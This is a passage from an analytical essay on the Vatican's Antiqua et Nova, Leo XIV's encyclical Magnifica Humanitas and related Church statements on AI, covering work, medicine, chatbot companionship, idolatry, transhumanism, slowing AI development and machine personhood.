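Employment figures from 2026 are mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

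These findings are compatible with the dicasteries' modest statement that AI is eliminating the need for some jobs (paragraph 68). They do not show that human labour is losing its economic value, which the same paragraph describes as a risk if AI becomes more powerful. Employment figures are also a poor measure of deskilling and surveillance, which affect people who keep their jobs. The gap among the young could still affect skills, because beginners learn a trade by doing its simpler tasks. If AI takes those over, fewer people will become experts who can check its work.

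The dicasteries would object to replacing workers even if the state paid everyone who lost a job. They take from Francis the view that work is a way of growing, forming relationships and sharing responsibility for the world (paragraphs 69 and 70). In *Laudato si'*, he wrote that technology should not "increasingly" replace human work, because this would harm humanity. Someone who dislikes their job and would happily take the money may not be persuaded. The tractor and the washing machine also replaced a great deal of work, and the dicasteries are grateful that technology has remedied evils. They give no test for telling a welcome replacement from a harmful one. Their closest guidance is that AI should assist human judgment and not replace it, which would protect a nurse or an editor better than someone who packs boxes.

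### Doctors and teachers

In healthcare, *Antiqua et Nova* welcomes AI that helps with diagnosis or reaches isolated patients (paragraph 72), but says decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person" (paragraph 74). It also rejects using AI to ration care mainly by cost or efficiency, and warns of a "medicine for the rich" in which wealthy people get the best preventive tools.

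Microsoft's results make the rule on treatment harder to apply. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) tested the company's system and generalist physicians on simulated cases in which they had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Two patients with the same cancer may reasonably want different treatments, so the dicasteries can consistently let AI make the diagnosis while a doctor and patient choose what to do. But most treatment follows from the diagnosis. A doctor who sets aside a system with that record will need a good reason, and one who always accepts its answer is no longer really making the decision.

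On education, the dicasteries worry most about the relationship between teacher and student. They think a physically present teacher can inspire students to want to learn in a way AI cannot (paragraph 79). They see AI as useful within that relationship for tailored support and quick feedback, especially where teachers are scarce. They object to programs that hand students an answer or write their text for them, and a footnote cites UNESCO's report that some experts call this "writing without thinking". Their one firm rule is that students and researchers should be open about using AI (paragraph 84).

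### Chatbots and companionship

The dicasteries call generative AI "a tool, not a person" (paragraph 59), citing Francis's G7 speech. *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Leo used almost the same words in October 2026. The dicasteries partly blame AI practitioners' language for blurring the difference between people and machines. They try to avoid doing the same, and footnote 7 explains that any human terms they use for AI are figurative.

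Antiqua et Nova expresses particular concern about children. A chatbot gives users what they ask for and requires nothing in return, and a child who gets used to this may come to treat people the same way, for instance by seeing a teacher as a mere source of information (paragraph 60).

Antiqua et Nova bases its account of empathy partly on the philosopher Edith Stein, citing her 1917 book on the subject. Empathy, on this account, means grasping what another person is living through while remaining aware that the experience is theirs. The dicasteries add that it involves recognising what is unique in someone and understanding even their silences (paragraph 61). In their view, emotions concern the whole person and depend heavily on the body, so a machine that produces sympathetic sentences only simulates empathy.

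*Antiqua et Nova* concludes that people should never present AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave wrong (paragraph 62). It also condemns using AI to deceive in education, relationships and sexuality. These judgments do not depend on the note's theory of empathy, because it would be wrong to let a lonely man believe that a machine writing to him was a woman in the next town, even if the machine had feelings.

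Many people who talk to chatbots for company know they are talking to a machine. The dicasteries still object, on the grounds that people grow through real relationships and that replacing these with technology puts "a lifeless image" in their place (paragraph 63). They approve of AI that helps people connect with one another. Finding out whether chatbots push people apart takes experiments. Showing that the empathy is simulated does not settle the question, because simulated sympathy might still comfort someone.

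Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 adults who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Compared with text, the voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence, but that advantage shrank among heavy users.

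These results are consistent with the dicasteries' warning but do not prove it. The participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, and it tested ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, not a product sold as a companion. All the participants were adults, so the study did not test the claim about children.

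### False images, surveillance and energy

A chatbot may give false information by accident, but people also make deepfakes, which are false images or recordings of real people, to harm those they depict. Quoting *Dignitas Infinita*, the dicasteries say that the victims suffer "real wounds in their human dignity" (paragraph 87). They also say that deepfakes do wider damage, because people start to doubt everything they see and hear, and each group settles on its own facts (paragraph 88). The dicasteries want regulation, and they ask everyone who shares AI-generated content to check that it is true. That is a lot to ask of ordinary users, since the dicasteries themselves say that such content closely resembles the truth.

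Antiqua et Nova defends privacy because data gives power over people. It warns that AI can infer how someone thinks from a small amount of information, and that governments can use surveillance to control believers (paragraphs 90 to 92). On "social scoring", the use of AI to evaluate people by their behaviour, characteristics or history, it quotes Francis's objection that a person's past should not take away the chance to change (paragraph 94). Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated area of life. The note's definition is much wider and would include a bank's credit model, which EU law allows under conditions. But in the passage it quotes, Francis asks only for caution about delegating such decisions to algorithms, which is a weaker demand than the EU's ban.

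On the environment, the dicasteries point out that "the cloud" consists of physical machines that use large amounts of energy and water, but they give no figures (paragraph 96). They say AI could forecast extreme weather and reduce energy use, but they do not estimate whether it would save more resources than it uses. Following Francis, they doubt that better technology will be enough unless people also change how they live (paragraph 97).

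### Idolatry

The note's last particular question is about God. Some scientists and futurists hope that AGI will bring unimaginable advances, and the dicasteries think that people who have lost touch with God may look to AI for meaning (paragraph 104). In footnote 9, the dicasteries criticise two related movements for treating the body as an obstacle. Transhumanists hope to overcome human limits through technology, and posthumanists expect technology to change humanity beyond recognition.

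Putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, which the Bible forbids. The psalmist mocked idols because they "have mouths but do not speak". AI does speak, or seems to, and the dicasteries think this could make it more seductive than a statue (paragraph 105). Even without literal worship, they think people risk making a substitute for God when they treat AI as a greater "Other" with which to share their lives and responsibilities.

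The dicasteries then argue that it is "not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself", which becomes enslaved to its own work. People design AI, train it on human writing and images, and keep it running with their labour, so whatever they admire in it is a "pale reflection" of humanity. On this account, a man who asks a chatbot how to live and obeys it as an oracle is obeying a mixture of what other people have written and what a company trained it to say.

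The claim that someone who worships AI is only worshipping humanity is useful to tell him, and it does not require belief in God. It is less convincing about a system that discovers things no human knew, as the AI systems behind the proofs of 2026 did. The more such a system exceeds what people put into it, the less it resembles a reflection of them. The religious prohibition would still stand, because the Bible also forbids worshipping the sun and the moon, which people did not make. A Christian could therefore accept that an AI was far more intelligent than any person and still hold that worshipping it was idolatry.

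## Reception, the 2026 encyclical and Fernández's later statements

Thomas Banchoff, who directs a centre for religion and world affairs at Georgetown University, observed in the American Catholic magazine Commonweal that journalists around the world wrote mostly about the note's calls for oversight and regulation of AI in 2025, in fields such as work, education and war. Much of the note, however, concerns what a human being is.

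O'Connell had found little new in the note, but Banchoff thought it an important contribution because he compared it with earlier popes' teaching. *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching, responded to industrial change but contained no real reflection on technology. Pius XII was the first pope to offer one. In 1953 he criticised a "technological spirit" that accepts as real only what people can express in formulas and calculations of usefulness. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council were more hopeful in *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), their document on the Church in the modern world. Later popes warned about technocracy, but Banchoff finds no systematic treatment of computers or the internet in their teaching.

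Banchoff admires the sharp line that Antiqua et Nova draws between human and machine intelligence. He thinks it answers people who assume that the mind is only the physical working of the brain. He calls that assumption an article of faith, along with the belief that computers might become conscious. But he concedes that the gap may close if scientists ever explain consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduce them in machines. The dicasteries make no such concession in footnote 10, where they say that even an AGI would remain merely functional. Banchoff's position is easier to defend because evidence could count against it.

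He also believes that the note "convincingly casts doubt" on the prospect of truly human-level AGI, but its argument cannot support that conclusion. Even if the dicasteries are right that machines do not think, a machine might still do everything that a thinking person does, and the proofs of 2026 were a major step in that direction.

Banchoff's main criticism is that the dicasteries do not fully deal with AI's growing ability to simulate people. Chatbots already imitate the tone and rhythm of conversation. He expects them to seem like caring persons once they can read emotions better and have access to someone's messages, purchases and movements, especially if companies build them into lifelike robots. People already treat their pets as human. He thinks the dicasteries foresaw this but were not alarmed, and he wants governments to regulate the psychological and social effects, above all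 on the young.

This is a little unfair, since the dicasteries warn about children who get used to undemanding chatbots (paragraph 60) and condemn passing AI off as a person (paragraph 62). But a ban on deception doesn't help a teenager who knows his confidant is a program and prefers it to his friends.

Ten days after the note, Andrea Tornielli defended its view in *AI* (2025), an article in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano. He first objected to the name "artificial intelligence", which he called misleading, and repeated that AI performs tasks but does not think. In places he went further than the note. *Antiqua et Nova* says that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment (paragraph 32), but Tornielli leaves out "currently". He also denies that AI has any genuinely creative capacity, whereas the note says that creativity needs a personal subjectivity for its *full* realisation.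 The proofs of 2026 are therefore stronger evidence against his version than against the note's.

Tornielli is more helpful on how to judge a particular application. Besides asking whether its ends and means respect human dignity, he wants people to ask whether it improves their relations with one another and with their surroundings, and whether it strengthens their shared responsibility for the common good. By this standard, an app that translates between two neighbours is better than one that saves them from having to talk.

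The note still offers legislators and company lawyers few specific rules. The dicasteries may have meant to leave these to others. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas*, which shares its title with Leo XIV's later encyclical, points out that the dicasteries apply subsidiarity to AI and want several levels of society to share decisions about regulation. Subsidiarity is the Catholic principle that larger authorities should leave to smaller ones what the smaller ones can do well. A school, for instance, can write better rules about essays than a parliament can, but no school or town can regulate a company whose models people use in every country. Tighe had said that the note was not the final word, and two more Vatican texts followed within sixteen months.

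### Quo vadis, humanitas?

The International Theological Commission published *Quo vadis, humanitas?* ("Where are you going, humanity?") on 4 March 2026. The commission advises the doctrinal dicastery, and Fernández presides over it as the dicastery's prefect. A group of nine under the priest Javier Prades López prepared the text, which the whole commission approved unanimously in 2025. Fernández authorised publication on 9 February 2026, after Leo XIV had given his approval. The discussions had begun in 2022, a year before Fernández took office, so he probably did not choose the subject.

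The theologians wrote for the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et Spes*, and AI is only part of their subject. They start from the fact that human beings know they are finite (paragraph 13). People can treat finite life as all there is, flee into an imaginary infinity or try to come to terms with their limits. The Christian answer is to live with the tension and hope for a fulfilment that comes as a gift.

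In footnote 9 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the dicasteries criticise transhumanists and posthumanists together for treating the body as an obstacle. The theologians separate the two movements (paragraphs 14 and 15). Transhumanists, as they describe them, put human beings at the centre and want science to free them from ageing and even death. The theologians consider this naive and arrogant. Posthumanists doubt that any human form is worth preserving and are content for the boundary between people and machines to dissolve. The theologians regard this as escapism that starts by devaluing humanity.

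The two groups need different answers. A woman who wants to live for a thousand years already thinks human life is precious, but she disagrees with the Church about whether more of it would fulfil her. Someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors needs to hear why humanity is worth preserving.

The theologians are less fair when they describe transhumanists as "naively uncritical" of scientific progress, since a person can want technology to defeat ageing and still fear what else it might do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, helped found the World Transhumanist Association and also did much to make the risk of human extinction from technology a subject of academic study.

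Mares (2026), in *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, reports the theologians' sharpest warning, that people who put total trust in technology risk exchanging the living God for a counterfeit "virtual God". The dicasteries had made a similar point about idolatry, but they had in mind people who look to AI for meaning or companionship. Total trust is a broader danger, because a government can hand its decisions to machines without anyone in it revering them.

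The theologians also object on social grounds. They argue that the dream of redesigning humanity rests on an individualistic view of people and relies on science alone to make them better off, while the laws of the market and profit often harm those with few opportunities (paragraph 22). A treatment that doubled the human lifespan would raise this problem if only the rich could afford it, but that would be a reason to share the treatment rather than refuse it.

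### Leo XIV's encyclical

According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican published it on 25 May. Leo had already connected AI with *Rerum Novarum* when he explained his choice of name. He said, in words that the International Theological Commission quotes, that the Church was responding to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that challenge "human dignity, justice and labour".

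The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas* describes *Antiqua et Nova* as the groundwork that the encyclical completed. The dicasteries analysed AI and set out the ethics, and Leo then gave the subject a wider scope and the full authority of papal social teaching. In *Address by His Eminence Card. Victor Manuel Fernández*, given at the encyclical's presentation on 25 May, Fernández pointed out that the encyclical, whose title means "magnificent humanity", is subtitled "in the age of artificial intelligence", not "on artificial intelligence". He spoke only about paragraphs 118 to 130, which he considered the most theological.

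In the first of these paragraphs Leo writes that people "do not flourish in spite of their limitations, but often through them" (paragraph 118), because limits leave room for compassion, unexpected generosity and the worship of God. He then lists things that wounded humanity has done well (paragraphs 122 to 125), including Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, Picasso's *Guernica*, the founding of the Red Cross and the United Nations, and Nelson Mandela's choice of forgiveness. He names Marie Curie and Martin Luther King, and honours parents, nurses, doctors and volunteers as "martyrs of everyday life". He concludes that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed" (paragraph 126).

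The dicasteries had distinguished human beings from machines mainly by denying that machines think, which made their argument vulnerable to each new AI ability. Leo's argument in these paragraphs does not depend on what AI can do. Mandela's forgiveness, for example, is just as admirable now that AI can prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. These paragraphs also come closer than the note did to the account of human identity that the Anglican critic cadoyle had asked for.

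A posthumanist could answer that the list shows only that people are sometimes admirable. Fernández himself spoke of humanity "murdering thousands of children and innocent people" in unjustifiable wars, and a successor species might write symphonies without such killing. Good deeds cannot settle the matter, since someone could always imagine a being with a better record. Fernández's main answer is that every human being has infinite dignity and never loses the God-given capacity for love. The examples make this vivid to people who already believe it but do not prove it to anyone else.

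### "False mysticism"

Most of what Fernández added in his own name on 25 May concerned transhumanism and posthumanism. He began with the common experience of enjoying a new device and soon feeling again that something is missing. Some posthumanists, he said, conclude that humanity has reached its expiry date and must make way for a new form of life. Fernández instead attributes the emptiness to an infinite space in people's hearts that no technology can fill.

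He called the idea of progress behind these movements a "false mysticism" and compared it with faith, hope and love, the three virtues that Christians believe join them to God. In the hyper-technological view, he said, trust in technology replaces faith, hope shrinks to waiting for the next product to relieve boredom, and people forget love because they prefer things to their brothers and sisters. He did not reject the wish to go beyond human limits but said, following paragraphs 127 and 128 of the encyclical, that people truly do so through grace, God's freely given help. He gave Francis of Assisi as an example of what grace can achieve.

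Fernández's description fits a bored consumer looking for a new gadget better than it fits a transhumanist, who may fund research into ageing after watching a parent lose her memory. Fernández said gratitude for medical technology was "beyond question", so he would presumably welcome a cure for dementia. But he did not say whether a drug that slowed ageing in general, and might also prevent dementia, would count as medicine or as an attempt to abolish a limit.

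He also quoted Leo's warning that people could get rid of all pain only if they were willing to "extinguish love as well" (paragraph 120). This is true of grief, because someone who could not grieve for a dead husband would hardly have loved him, but not of toothache. Leo claims only that limits are *not always* flaws to correct, so Catholics can accept anaesthetics without contradiction. They would still have to decide about each limit separately, with little help from the argument. People who live to eighty do not seem less compassionate than their ancestors who died at forty.

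Fernández also said that the human person has a spiritual dimension, "created directly by God", which technology cannot reproduce. Antiqua et Nova had left this Thomist claim undeveloped. Fernández stated it as a matter of faith, without the philosophical arguments that a functionalist would ask for.

### Madrid: power, speed and war

On 30 September 2026 Fernández spoke about the encyclical again, at an event with Andrés Allamand of the Ibero-American General Secretariat at Comillas, a pontifical university in Madrid. According to *Cardenal Fernández* (2026), a Vatican News report reprinted in El Pregonero, the Archdiocese of Washington's Spanish-language newspaper, he said that the underlying question was the care of humanity and that advances in AI had strengthened proposals to replace humanity. He hoped instead for "complementation", in which technology serves dignity, the common good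 and fraternity without denying the value that human beings have before any technology.

Fernández spent less time on power in May, but in Madrid he treated it as one of the keys to the encyclical. Groups with more access to technological progress are gaining impressive power, he said, and the question is who will be able to limit it. He ended by quoting a sentence from *Quo vadis, humanitas?* about unstoppable technological development that favours people who already have great power, and about the duty to look towards the poorest.

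InfoVaticana's *Fernández diserta en Madrid sobre Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) adds that he asked for "prudence, strict controls and even slowing down" for certain developments in AI. He explained that slowing down meant preventing technology from advancing under its own momentum without regard to ethics, and that it did not mean opposing technology. InfoVaticana is critical of Fernández, and its headline emphasizes the empty seats in the hall. The Vatican News report does not mention slowing down, but the two accounts agree closely on the rest of the speech, and InfoVaticana quotes the phrase directly. Since he was explaining the encyclical, the idea may be Leo's as much as his own.

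A slowdown in AI development would go further than the conditions Antiqua et Nova set in 2025, which mostly concern how people use AI. A bank could meet all of them while its supplier built stronger models as fast as possible. Antiqua et Nova also repeats Francis's appeal to reconsider the development of autonomous weapons, which applies to developers but covers only one kind of product.

The note contains a good reason for slowing down. The dicasteries observe that harm from AI may appear only years later (paragraph 44), and a slower pace would give people time to notice it before the next system arrives. But useful things would arrive later too, including the medical advances for which Fernández is grateful. It is also hard to see who would slow down first. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster one, and governments have the same worry about their rivals. Fernández's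 question about who can limit this power therefore applies to his own proposal, and neither account of the speech gives his answer.

According to InfoVaticana, he linked risk to dignity, saying that the dangers of economic and technological change fall more easily on the poor because they often "count for nothing". He asked Catholics to watch over them as "humble sentinels". He also restated the principle of *Dignitas Infinita*, that a person's dignity lasts from gestation to the last second of life, regardless of where they were born or whether they are black, in prison, gay or disabled.

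In paragraph 192 of the encyclical, Leo invites Catholics to move beyond just-war theory, the tradition that sets out when a war can be morally right. Fernández called this a great novelty. According to El Pregonero, he said that legitimate defence remains, but only "in the strictest sense", and rejected the wider use of the theory to excuse "preventive wars" full of "collateral damage". He then recalled the terrorist attack of 7 October and called Israel's response in Gaza an "unbearable and unjustified massacre", according to InfoVaticana.

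On this reading, Leo narrows the theory more than he abandons it, since states may still defend themselves. The narrowing affects the argument about AI weapons. A government might claim that precise autonomous weapons make a preventive strike acceptable because they would kill few bystanders. Under the strict view this claim fails, however accurate the weapons are, because a preventive strike is not defence. But a country that wants cheap autonomous drones to repel an invasion is defending itself even in the strictest sense, so the case against its drones still has to rest on objections to the weapons themselves.

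### Personhood for machines

Leo partly answered the question about power when he spoke to AI scientists on 30 October. According to Catholic World News, he believes that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. That partly addresses the complaint about missing rules, although the Geneva talks three weeks later showed how easily one or two governments can hold such institutions back.

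In the same speech he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. UNESCO's member states had taken the same position on legal personhood in 2021. The argument doesn't depend on whether machines can think, since companies are legal persons and nobody supposes they have minds. If the law treated a credit model as a person, the bank that refused the woman in the earlier example could tell her to sue the model, which owns nothing.

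The danger of blurred responsibility, which is Leo's reason, is a strong argument against making machines liable for what they do. It is a weaker argument against giving them any rights at all, because the law gives rights to newborn babies, who are not liable for anything. If a machine could suffer, that danger would justify keeping its makers liable but not ignoring its suffering.
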